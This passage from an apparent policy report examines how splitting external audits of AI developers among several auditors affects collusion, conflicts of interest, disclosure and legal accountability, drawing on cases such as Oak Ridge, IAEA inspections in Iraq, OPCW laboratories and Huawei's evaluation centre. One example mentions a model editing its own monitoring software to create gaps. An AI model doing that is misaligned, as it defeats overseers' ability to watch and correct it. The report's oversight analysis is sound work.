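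The mechanism depends on what each auditor knows about the value of its silence. Suppose a developer would lose 2 if one of two damaging facts came out and 10 if both did. An auditor that knows both facts can ask for almost 10 to hide them. Now suppose two auditors know one fact each, and neither knows what the other has found. One auditor's silence is worth 8 to the developer if the other reports its fact, but only 2 if the other has nothing to report or keeps quiet. An auditor that wants to be sure the developer accepts can therefore ask for no more than 2, so the two together can safely ask for only 4.

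Smaller incentives are therefore enough to keep separate auditors honest. A reward for reporting a problem, or a penalty for concealing it, has to be worth more than 10 to a single auditor, but only more than 2 to each of the separate ones. This is roughly what Laffont and Martimort mean when they say that competition between regulators relaxes the constraints needed to prevent collusion.

Their result holds only if the regulators make "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its private circumstances. In the example, an auditor willing to gamble could ask for 8. That would be worthwhile if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that the other auditor would report, since 0.25 × 8 = 2. The auditors could also defeat the arrangement by sharing what they know and bargaining jointly. A ban on contact between them makes this harder, but it also hides cross-boundary risks.

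The argument also depends on somebody providing the reward or penalty. Without a reward or penalty, splitting the audit lets the developer buy silence for 4 instead of up to 10. The published terms at OpenAI and Anthropic include no payment to auditors for reporting bad news, although an auditor that uncovers a serious problem may gain in reputation.

Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of being captured under any arrangement, independently of the others, and an honest auditor always reports what it sees. In the second column, someone also combines the honest auditors' reports.

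| Arrangement | A problem in one compartment stays hidden | A problem that needs facts from two compartments stays hidden | Some compartment has no honest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor with full access | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Split audit, one auditor per compartment | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| Split audit, two auditors per compartment | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Two auditors with full access | 1% | 1% | 1% |

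If each of four auditors independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. Splitting the audit doesn't change the chance that a problem inside one compartment stays hidden. It nearly doubles that chance for a problem that can be found only by combining facts from two auditors, because the developer needs to capture only one of them. Splitting helps mainly against the worst case, reducing the chance that the developer captures every auditor from 10% to 0.01%. Assigning a second auditor to the same matter helps much more with any particular problem, reducing the chance that it stays hidden from 10% to 1%.

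Besides charging a fee and adding to the risk of leaks, the second auditor may wrongly object to a safe model. Laffont (2013), in *Multiregulation and Development*, distinguishes between accepting a bad project and rejecting a good one. If a developer needs both auditors' approval to release a model, and each independently objects to 10% of safe models, at least one of them will object to 19% of safe models. Someone other than the developer should then decide which objections are right.

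### Who chooses and pays the auditors

The 1% figure assumes that the two auditors face separate pressures. If the same company chooses and pays both, they may give way for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer pressures both auditors into giving way, and that each auditor's total risk of giving way is still 10%. The chance that both give way is then about 5.3%, so nearly half of the benefit of adding a second auditor is lost.

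Commercial ties outside the audit can add to the pressure. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

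The letter's argument is sound even if everyone at Accenture and Faculty is honest, because readers cannot see why an auditor left something out. Suppose an auditor that hides a problem has a 50% chance of eventually being found out and paying a penalty of 40, so hiding it costs 20 on average. If an honest report would lose the auditor more than 20 in other business, the penalty is too small to deter it from hiding the problem. A firm that sells the developer nothing else risks losing only the audit fee.

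Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are not settled. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5's ability to speed up AI research under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Unpaid work removes one source of pressure on METR, but it still needs the developer's permission for access.

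An organisation that depends less on such permission can be blunter. A reader of Buck Shlegeris's notes compared AI auditors to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because the client was too valuable to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that Redwood was mostly not in that position. He wrote that losing its official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" but "by no means an existential threat".

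Splitting the audit has mixed effects on this kind of pressure. Each of four auditors has less of the developer's money to lose than a sole auditor would. But the developer can more believably threaten to replace one of four specialists, because a sole auditor that has spent years learning how the company works is harder to replace. Fixed terms would help, as would requiring the developer to explain publicly why it dismissed an auditor. The developer could also let its board choose one auditor and a government body another, so that the same executives do not hold power over both.

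### What each report should disclose

It is unfair to blame an auditor for a problem it asked to investigate and could not, but an auditor can too easily claim afterwards that it lacked access. Written disclosures can settle such disputes if the auditors make them before anyone discovers a missed problem. The examples come from the fictional developer.

| Disclosure | Who can write it | Example | Who should answer for a problem hidden there |
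|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each auditor | "We examined the compute accounts and monitoring records for June" | That auditor |
| Refusals | Each auditor | "We asked for the training records of an unlabelled job, and the company refused" | The developer |
| Redactions | Each auditor, within agreed limits | "The company removed a figure on which our second conclusion depends" | The developer, if the removed text would have revealed the problem |
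| Material no auditor examined | The lead auditor or the developer | "Nobody examined the servers the company rents" | Whoever drew the boundaries |

The last disclosure is the easiest to forget. Each auditor knows what it left out but not whether another auditor covered it, so four accurate reports may never mention that something went unaudited. Somebody has to compare all the auditors' scopes with the designers' list of the company's systems and affiliates. At OpenAI, readers can make a rough comparison from the public descriptions, but nobody has the job of publishing a complete one.

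Auditors could misuse these disclosures to protect themselves, since an auditor whose report lists 40 pages of exclusions has little left to answer for. An exclusion should therefore count as a defence only if the auditor asked for the missing material and explained how its absence weakened the conclusion. An auditor that never asked should share the blame for the missed problem.

If every auditor used the same form, readers could also compare one developer with another. Shlegeris thinks this helps if the aim is to push developers to behave better. He warns that it may backfire if the aim is to tell people how large the overall risk is, because developers that are easily compared have more to lose by sharing private information. It is probably still worth standardising how auditors report refusals and unexamined material, since listing them reveals little about a developer's technology.

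### Several auditors under current laws

Illinois comes closest to requiring a single signatory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed in May 2026, requires a large developer to retain "a third party", which must produce a report signed by "the lead auditor certifying the results". LegiScan lists no later House amendments. The Act does not mention using several auditing firms, but it calls for the third party to have experience employing or contracting with technical experts. A split audit could probably satisfy this wording if it had a lead auditor, but four separate reports with no overall signature probably could not.

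However, the signature does not expose the lead auditor to any penalty under the Act, because the civil penalties apply only to developers. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the audit requirement could cover, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. The Act gives private citizens no new right to sue, though it leaves existing legal remedies in place. An auditor that misses a problem therefore answers mainly to the developer that hired it, and the developer may prefer that the problem was missed.

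The Act deals with conflicts of interest more directly. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results, though it still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Anthropic's with Accenture would count.

The auditor must describe in its report its methods, the kind of information it reviewed, its staff and their conflicts of interest. It need not list what the developer refused to show or what nobody examined. The developer must publish a redacted copy, describing the nature of its redactions and the reasons for them, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. But the Act lets the developer restrict the auditor's note-taking and forbid it to keep documents, so an auditor later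 accused of missing a problem might have no papers of its own to use in its defense.

California relies more on penalties for individual auditors. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting a "covered" audit, which checks controls needed to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor must give the company a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's rules. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general. This resembles the rule that each auditor answers for its part, although the official summary of the law does not cover how several auditors should divide one audit.

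In a split audit, the auditors might answer to different authorities. California's Board of Accountancy investigates licensed accounting firms that break the law's rules, while the Government Operations Agency can investigate an AI evaluation lab. If the firm and the lab blamed each other for a problem that fell between their parts of the audit, each authority might examine only the auditor it oversees.

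The register's independence rules are broader than Illinois's in one respect, because they cover any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's judgement. An earlier draft of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

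A second California law lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. The state must develop procedures for suspending or removing an organization, and these procedures must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

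Earlier drafts would have protected developers much more. One made certification a defence against liability for injury or property damage, and another made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Either version would have been risky in a split audit, because a certificate from an auditor that saw only part of the company could have protected the developer. Under the final law, if no auditor examined the connection that failed, a victim can point that out.

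For now, legal action after an incident is likely to target the developer. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported.

Europe's Digital Services Act already requires outside audits for online content. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares Illinois's requirement to it and to a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children. The shared idea is that companies have to show that their controls work, not just describe them. But an audit of an online platform doesn't usually involve a secret as worth stealing as a frontier model's weights, so frontier AI developers have a stronger reason to split their audits.

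The White House Accord is the loosest of these arrangements, and it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under a later clause, a board committee receives reports from "external auditors and evaluators", so the text seems to allow several. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

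The Accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and calls for the board committee to ensure that the company fixes "any issues identified". It makes nobody responsible for an issue that the auditors miss. The committee will receive all the reports, so it is the obvious body to check whether they fit together, but its members also answer for the company whose failures they would be looking for.

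## What secret programmes, weapons inspectors and security agreements show

Governments were checking secret work long before AI developers existed. Their auditors examine secret defence contracts, their inspectors look for hidden weapons, and Britain and the United States have tried to verify the products of Chinese technology firms. In each case, somebody limited what the people responsible for finding problems could see, though none was a split audit of an AI developer.

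### Secret defence contracts

The US Department of Defense runs its most sensitive projects as special access programmes. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs a specific reason to know about a programme before learning about it, and the programme's security officers keep a list of everyone who has access. Some programmes are "carved out", meaning the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary has removed them from oversight by the agency that normally supervises security at contractors.

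In principle, auditors can get access to secret programmes. Under a 2013 Department of Defense instruction, employees with audit duties for a programme counted as needing to know about it, provided they met the other conditions for access. The field detachment of the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which had about 450 staff in 2015, audited these programmes' contract costs.

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General audited the detachment at the request of the office that oversees these programmes. DoD OIG (2017) found that the detachment did not know which secret contracts existed. It usually learned of one when the government office running the programme asked it for a service, such as signing a payment voucher. Its staff knew that some of these offices had not been forthcoming, and one branch office knew of a large secret contract that was missing from the annual audit plan. The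 detachment's director said she could not guarantee that it had identified every secret contract.

This failure is more basic than those of the fictional developer's auditors, who knew that the other compartments existed. An auditor that has never heard of a compartment cannot ask for access to it or report a refusal.

The detachment's managers also lacked access to many of the programmes they were supposed to plan for. At several offices only one person knew about a given programme, so neither that person's supervisor nor the branch manager could review the work. DCAA's director disputed this, saying that someone else with the right access supervised such audits and that the agency had other ways to discover programmes, including notices of new contracts. DoD OIG replied that those notices might not show whether a contract is secret.

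The barriers between programmes were weaker in practice than in the rules. Staff at two branch offices kept papers from different programmes in the same safe drawers without the required agreements. Nobody knew how many employees had access to secret programmes, and the detachment had never formally ended the access of some who had left. It had also lost its detailed records of security incidents from before 2015, which would have made any leak hard to trace.

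Those records disappeared when the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency, shut down a computer network in August 2014. The detachment was allowed to use the network only for that agency's material but was also processing other customers' secrets on it. Enforcing that limit reduced the amount of auditing, because auditors then had to work on paper and supervisors withdrew requests for classified assignments.

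Another dispute was about facts that are harmless separately but secret when combined, like the three published figures that together reveal the size of a training run. The detachment's supervisors themselves decided how secret an audit report was. DoD OIG wanted each programme's own security officers to decide, because a supervisor might not notice what the combined facts revealed. DCAA's director did not agree that the rules required this. If an AI auditor let the developer decide how secret a report was, the developer would have another way to suppress findings.

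The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has since replaced the 2015 volume that the inspectors applied. According to Fix's *DCAA Says Good-Bye to Its Field Detachment* (2025), DCAA abolished the detachment as a separate unit in October 2025 and spread most of its work across directorates for land, sea and air. Fix, a former DCAA manager, expects some cultural changes in directorates that mostly handle unclassified work. GRF CPAs' *Reorganized and Refocused* describes the same reorganisation of the agency, which had about 4,500 auditors. Putting secret and ordinary audits under one manager may make them easier to connect, but it also brings the secrets closer to people with less practice in protecting them.

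The comparison with AI is limited because the detachment checked what contractors charged, not whether their products were safe, and its staff were government employees with clearances. AI auditors mostly work under contract instead, so a developer has more reason to worry that they will leak information and less reason to fear that they will overrule it.

### The Pentagon's own accounts

The Inspector General is also responsible for auditing the whole department's accounts and may hire private firms to help, much as in the group audits of multinational companies. In the year to September 2025, more than 1,600 auditors took part and 22 parts of the department published separate accounts, according to DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026). (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) DoD OIG's *Independent Auditor’s Reports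 on the DoD FY 2025 Financial Statements* explains that the Inspector General considered the firms' results and carried out its own procedures on the combined accounts.

Eleven of the 22 parts received clean opinions, nine received disclaimers and one received a qualified opinion. The remaining part was halfway through a two-year audit. The Inspector General issued a disclaimer for the department as a whole, declining to give an opinion even though half the parts had passed. It was the eighth such disclaimer in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

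Some of the problems were not specific to one part of the department. The department had not entered assets from the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which builds the F-35, into its official property records. DoW OIG lists this as a weakness of the whole department instead of assigning it to the Army, Navy or Air Force. An auditor who examined only one service could have approved its records without discovering that the programme's assets were missing from the records of the whole department.

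From 2002 Congress limited the Defense Department's Inspector General to auditing information that the department's managers said was ready, and the first full audit took place only in 2018, according to DoD OIG's *Understanding the Results of the Audit* (2025). Congress now requires a clean opinion by the end of 2028. *DOD Has Never Passed a Full Financial Audit*, testimony from Congress's own auditors at GAO, raises concerns about the department's plan to meet that deadline through more central coordination, manual testing and AI tools. A better method of combining audit reports will not help much if the underlying records are unreliable.

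### Hiding secret activities in public accounts

Complete public accounts could reveal a secret programme, for instance through a sudden increase in one agency's spending. *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018), issued by FASAB, the board that sets US federal accounting rules, therefore lets agencies alter what they publish. An agency may move an amount from one line to another without explanation, or leave out a disclosure, as long as its overall result and net position stay the same. It may also move a whole organisation into another agency's accounts, which can change both agencies' totals. The board can permit further changes through classified interpretations.

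Every agency must print the same one-sentence notice that the rules allow such changes, and none may disclose whether it made any. Some commenters on the draft wanted the notice only where an agency had altered something, but the board concluded that this would itself reveal secrets. Readers could have identified the agencies with something to hide and watched for changes from year to year.

During the audit, the agency tells an auditor with the right clearance what it altered and how. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) objected that agencies could now misrepresent their spending on particular items, but acknowledged that they would keep accurate accounts for a classified audit.

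Unlike the government, AI auditors have been moving towards disclosing redactions, as METR did with Anthropic's. The government's uniform notice protects secrets better, because even the existence of a redaction can be informative, but readers can't tell from it how far to trust a particular report. It is tolerable only because cleared auditors and elected officials can see the real figures. A developer that wanted the same rule would need a reader outside its management with the same access.

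### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War the US Army tried to confine knowledge of the atomic bomb to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. The plant at Oak Ridge, which separated the explosive form of uranium, had to work without most of it. The physicist Richard Feynman later described the consequences in a talk. He was a good storyteller and often the hero of his own stories, so the details are less certain than those in an official record.

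Feynman writes in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that most workers did not know even that much. Staff kept mismeasuring the uranium. Another physicist, Emilio Segrè, insisted on visiting despite the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

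The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But it did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. A much smaller amount dissolved in water could therefore start a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room, and Feynman found more in the room on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so somebody who checked each room separately could have approved both and missed the danger they posed together.

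A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them. On instructions from Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, he added that the laboratory could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The plant's staff then formed groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers redesigned the new building.

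Written assumptions between auditors have the same weakness as the colonel's rules. An auditor told only to "report any monitoring gap longer than ten minutes" will ignore a nine-minute gap that recurs every night. If it also knows that the concern is a model editing its own monitoring software, it can recognise that the short gaps matter. Explaining the concern reveals something about the developer's weaknesses, but usually much less than sharing the underlying records would.

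Feynman saw a similar effect among the young technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. The Army had told them nothing about the purpose of their work, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain it, they finished nine in three months, or nine times as many per month. The explanation was not the only cause of the improvement, because Feynman had also just replaced a manager who was neglecting the group.

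Secrecy between the sites did not prevent the worst leak, because Klaus Fuchs, who passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, worked at Los Alamos, where the information was concentrated. Feynman recalled that after the war, the man who decided which papers to declassify grew tired of walking to the guarded library, so he kept copies of everything in nine filing cabinets. All nine had the same combination, which Feynman guessed from the digits of the mathematical constant *e*. A lead auditor may also be tempted to keep a complete copy for convenience.

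Oak Ridge is an imperfect comparison for an audit because it was a wartime factory whose staff were in physical danger. Oppenheimer's condition is the part that applies best to auditing. He refused to take responsibility for a plant whose staff lacked the necessary information, which made the people who controlled that information choose between secrecy and his approval. An auditor can force the same choice by declining to sign.

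### Nuclear inspections in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have given up nuclear weapons do not secretly use nuclear material to make them. Before 1991 its inspectors worked mostly site by site. A country declared its facilities and the material in each, and the inspectors compared the records with what they could count and measure. In Iraq they regularly visited the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place.

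After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. In the summer of 1991 its inspectors uncovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, partly with the electromagnetic method that Oak Ridge had used. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. Iraq later admitted that, after invading Kuwait, it had also planned to extract bomb material from the reactor fuel the inspectors were counting.

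The IAEA alone was responsible for all the sites in Iraq, so this was not a split audit. Its inspectors could have shared everything they knew about Tuwaitha's declared buildings and still not found the secret programme. The agency's agreement with Iraq covered all the country's nuclear material and allowed special inspections beyond the usual places, but the agency had kept to the declared sites and had little information about where else to look. The audits of FTX had a similar gap because they did not cover Alameda.

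The IAEA responded by gathering more kinds of evidence and assessing each state as a whole. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997, a country declares more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles of uranium, which may reveal undeclared work. The agency combines these results with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments to reach its conclusion about the state.

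To decide what to inspect in a country, analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency work out the plausible routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, then look for evidence of the steps along each route. Designers of an AI audit could do the same. To train a large undisclosed model, a developer would need to obtain chips, power them, assign engineers and store the resulting weights. An auditor could compare supplier invoices, electricity bills, staff records and storage systems with the declared projects, without needing to know in advance which department was hiding the run.

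Russia and several other countries objected to the approach in the early 2010s, saying that judgements about a whole state could be subjective and might rest on intelligence supplied by that state's rivals. The IAEA's director general responded with explanatory reports to its board in 2013 and 2014. A similar objection could arise in AI if an auditor relied on tips from a competing developer.

Combining inspection with intelligence can also cause leaks. A separate UN commission searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A developer that lets a government body take part in its audit may likewise fear that the government will use what it learns for other purposes.

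Iraq provides some evidence that the wider approach works. In March 2003, after renewed inspections, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion reached the same conclusion. However, the inspectors had exceptional powers in Iraq, and the Additional Protocol binds only countries that accept it.

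A state has an army, can expel inspectors, and has a large territory in which to hide a programme. A developer has fewer places to hide a large computing job and must obey national law, but it can rent computers abroad or work through an affiliate.

### Two laboratories and a planted sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides knowledge differently. When its inspectors send a sample elsewhere for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse it. The OPCW codes the samples and includes controls, and does not tell the outside laboratories which is which. One control is a blank that contains no relevant chemical, and another is a sample to which the OPCW's own laboratory has added a known one.

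Each laboratory therefore sees all of the evidence but little of its context. It cannot easily favour one country if it does not know where a vial came from, and two laboratories can expose each other's mistakes. A laboratory that misses the chemical planted in a control sample, or finds one in the blank, has shown that its other results are unreliable. The OPCW knows the origins, compares the results and reports the conclusion. Laboratories must pass regular tests to remain on its list, so they can lose their place for poor work.

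A few controls are likely to catch a laboratory only if it often makes mistakes. If a laboratory gets one sample in five wrong, independently each time, the chance that it makes at least one mistake is 49% with three controls (1 − 0.8^3) and 89% with ten. Two laboratories that pass their controls and agree on the real sample provide much better evidence than either alone, unless both use the same faulty method.

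The arrangement came under pressure in 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, which he presented as evidence against the British account. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a BZ precursor in the control sample, and that the precursor had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. A confidential result had reached a government without the context needed to interpret it, and the OPCW had to disclose part of its quality check to correct the minister's claim.

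That April, Dutch authorities also caught four Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network from a neighbouring hotel's car park. The authorities said the men had planned to go on to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. Because the analysis was divided, the officers had several targets, and they went first for the OPCW, which held all the results.

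AI auditors could borrow the method for narrow questions. Someone with full access could remove names from records of a model's behaviour, mix in invented records that contain known misconduct, and give the same set to two evaluation labs. Each lab would have to identify the misconduct without knowing which developer or model it was judging. It might still guess, because a model's writing style or tools can identify its maker more easily than a chemical identifies a country. An anonymous record may also omit what makes the behaviour dangerous, such as the model's permission to edit the software that monitors it.

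### Huawei's evaluation centre

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, to examine the security of the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff had British security clearances and could read the company's source code. In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's spy agencies for Parliament, objected that Huawei employed the staff who checked its equipment.

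The government responded by setting up an oversight board in 2014. It was chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its members came from government, the telephone companies and Huawei. Every year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters. The board combined that audit with the centre's technical findings, reported to the National Security Adviser and published its annual reports.

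The two kinds of audit reached different conclusions. Ernst & Young found no serious problem with the centre's independence, while the centre found so many problems in the equipment that from 2018 the board could offer only limited assurance. The board's 2019 report described one product with 70 full copies of a common security library, in four versions. With so many copies and versions, it is easy to miss one when fixing a flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state.

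The staff could not be sure that the source code they read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not reliably produce the same result twice. This doubt undermined everything else they had learned. The statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues suggest would address the same doubt about AI models.

Huawei was paying for the centre when the board published these criticisms, which shows that an auditor can be funded by a company and still criticise it. Security clearances, a board with a government chair and a yearly check on independence probably all helped make this possible. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer would have at most some of these protections.

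The board could not make Huawei fix the defects it described. In 2019 it reported no material progress on the problems from the year before. In July 2020 the British government ordered networks to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G systems by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials doubted that they could manage the resulting risks.

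### TikTok's draft agreement

TikTok's proposal to the US government came closest to splitting a technology company's audit among several auditors. The government feared that China could use TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. In August 2022 TikTok submitted a draft national security agreement of about 90 pages, which it had negotiated with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

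Under the draft, a new subsidiary with directors acceptable to the government would have controlled Americans' data. The American software company Oracle would have stored the data, inspected the source code and built the app from the inspected version. There would also have been a separate source code inspector, a monitor to watch compliance, and auditors to check cybersecurity and other obligations. These bodies would have reported to the government, which could have ordered the service to shut down in the United States after certain violations.

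The government decided that this was not enough, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned. The Justice Department argued in court that year that ByteDance would still have developed much of the software and the system that recommends videos, and that some data about Americans could still have gone to China. It also argued that neither the government nor Oracle could see enough to detect every violation. The agreement would therefore have depended on ByteDance's good faith, which the government did not trust.

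The size of the task was part of the argument. According to the department, TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. Oracle would have had to review about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance kept changing the code. More auditors could have shared the reading, but someone would still have had to check how the parts worked together.

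TikTok replied that the government had stopped negotiating seriously without explaining what was wrong, and that the power to shut the service down would have been a strong deterrent. A federal appeals court and then the Supreme Court upheld the law. The judges gave weight to the government's assessment and did not have to decide whether the auditors would have failed. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with ByteDance keeping a stake of less than a fifth.

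The agreement never took effect, so there is no record of what its auditors would have missed or leaked. It does show the point at which one government considered outside checks inadequate. American officials may trust an American AI developer more than ByteDance, so they could accept the kind of arrangement they refused in this case, but a foreign government that relied on the same developer might not accept it.

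### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who saw what | Who combined it | What leaked | What was missed | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret defence contracts | Cleared auditors saw the programmes they knew about | The field detachment, without full access | Unclear, since incident records were lost | Contracts that customers did not mention | The detachment's managers, to the Inspector General |
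| Pentagon accounts | Private firms saw their own parts | The Inspector General | The rules let agencies hide secret activities | Assets outside the official records | The Inspector General for the opinion, managers for the records |
| Oak Ridge | Most staff saw only their own task | Los Alamos | The bomb's design, through a spy at Los Alamos | The danger of uranium in water and across a wall | Los Alamos refused to answer for uninformed staff |
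| Iraq before 1991 | IAEA inspectors saw the declared sites | The IAEA | The reported spying came later, through a UN commission | The undeclared enrichment programme | Iraq, to the IAEA's board and the Security Council |
| Chemical samples | Laboratories saw coded samples | The OPCW | A laboratory result in 2018 | Anything outside the samples | The laboratories for their analysis, the OPCW for the conclusion |
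| Huawei | The centre saw the source code, Ernst & Young the centre's independence | The oversight board | No leak publicly confirmed | Whether networks ran the code that the centre had read | Huawei for the defects, the board for its assurance |
| TikTok's draft | Oracle, inspectors and auditors would each have had separate duties | The US government | Never tested | Never tested | TikTok, which risked a shutdown |

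The most consistent warning from these cases is that the organisation under examination can influence the list from which an audit starts, and so where the examiners look. The field detachment relied on customers to mention their contracts, the IAEA relied on Iraq to declare its sites, and the Pentagon's managers long decided which of their records were ready for audit. Better communication between auditors would not have corrected this. At least one of a developer's auditors needs the right to search for undeclared work, and evidence from outside the developer, such as suppliers' invoices.

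Limiting what specialists know does less harm when someone can state their question in advance. A chemist can identify the contents of a vial without knowing where it came from. The staff at Oak Ridge, by contrast, needed to know the physics to recognise a danger that the Army had misunderstood. An AI developer can therefore safely hide more from an evaluator who scores a fixed test than from one who investigates strange behaviour.

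The cases also suggest that honest findings can go years without being acted on. The Pentagon has received eight disclaimers in a row, and Huawei's oversight board repeated its warnings until the government changed policy for another reason. The auditors did part of their job by refusing to give more assurance than they had, but any improvement depended on others who could withhold money, approval or access to a market.
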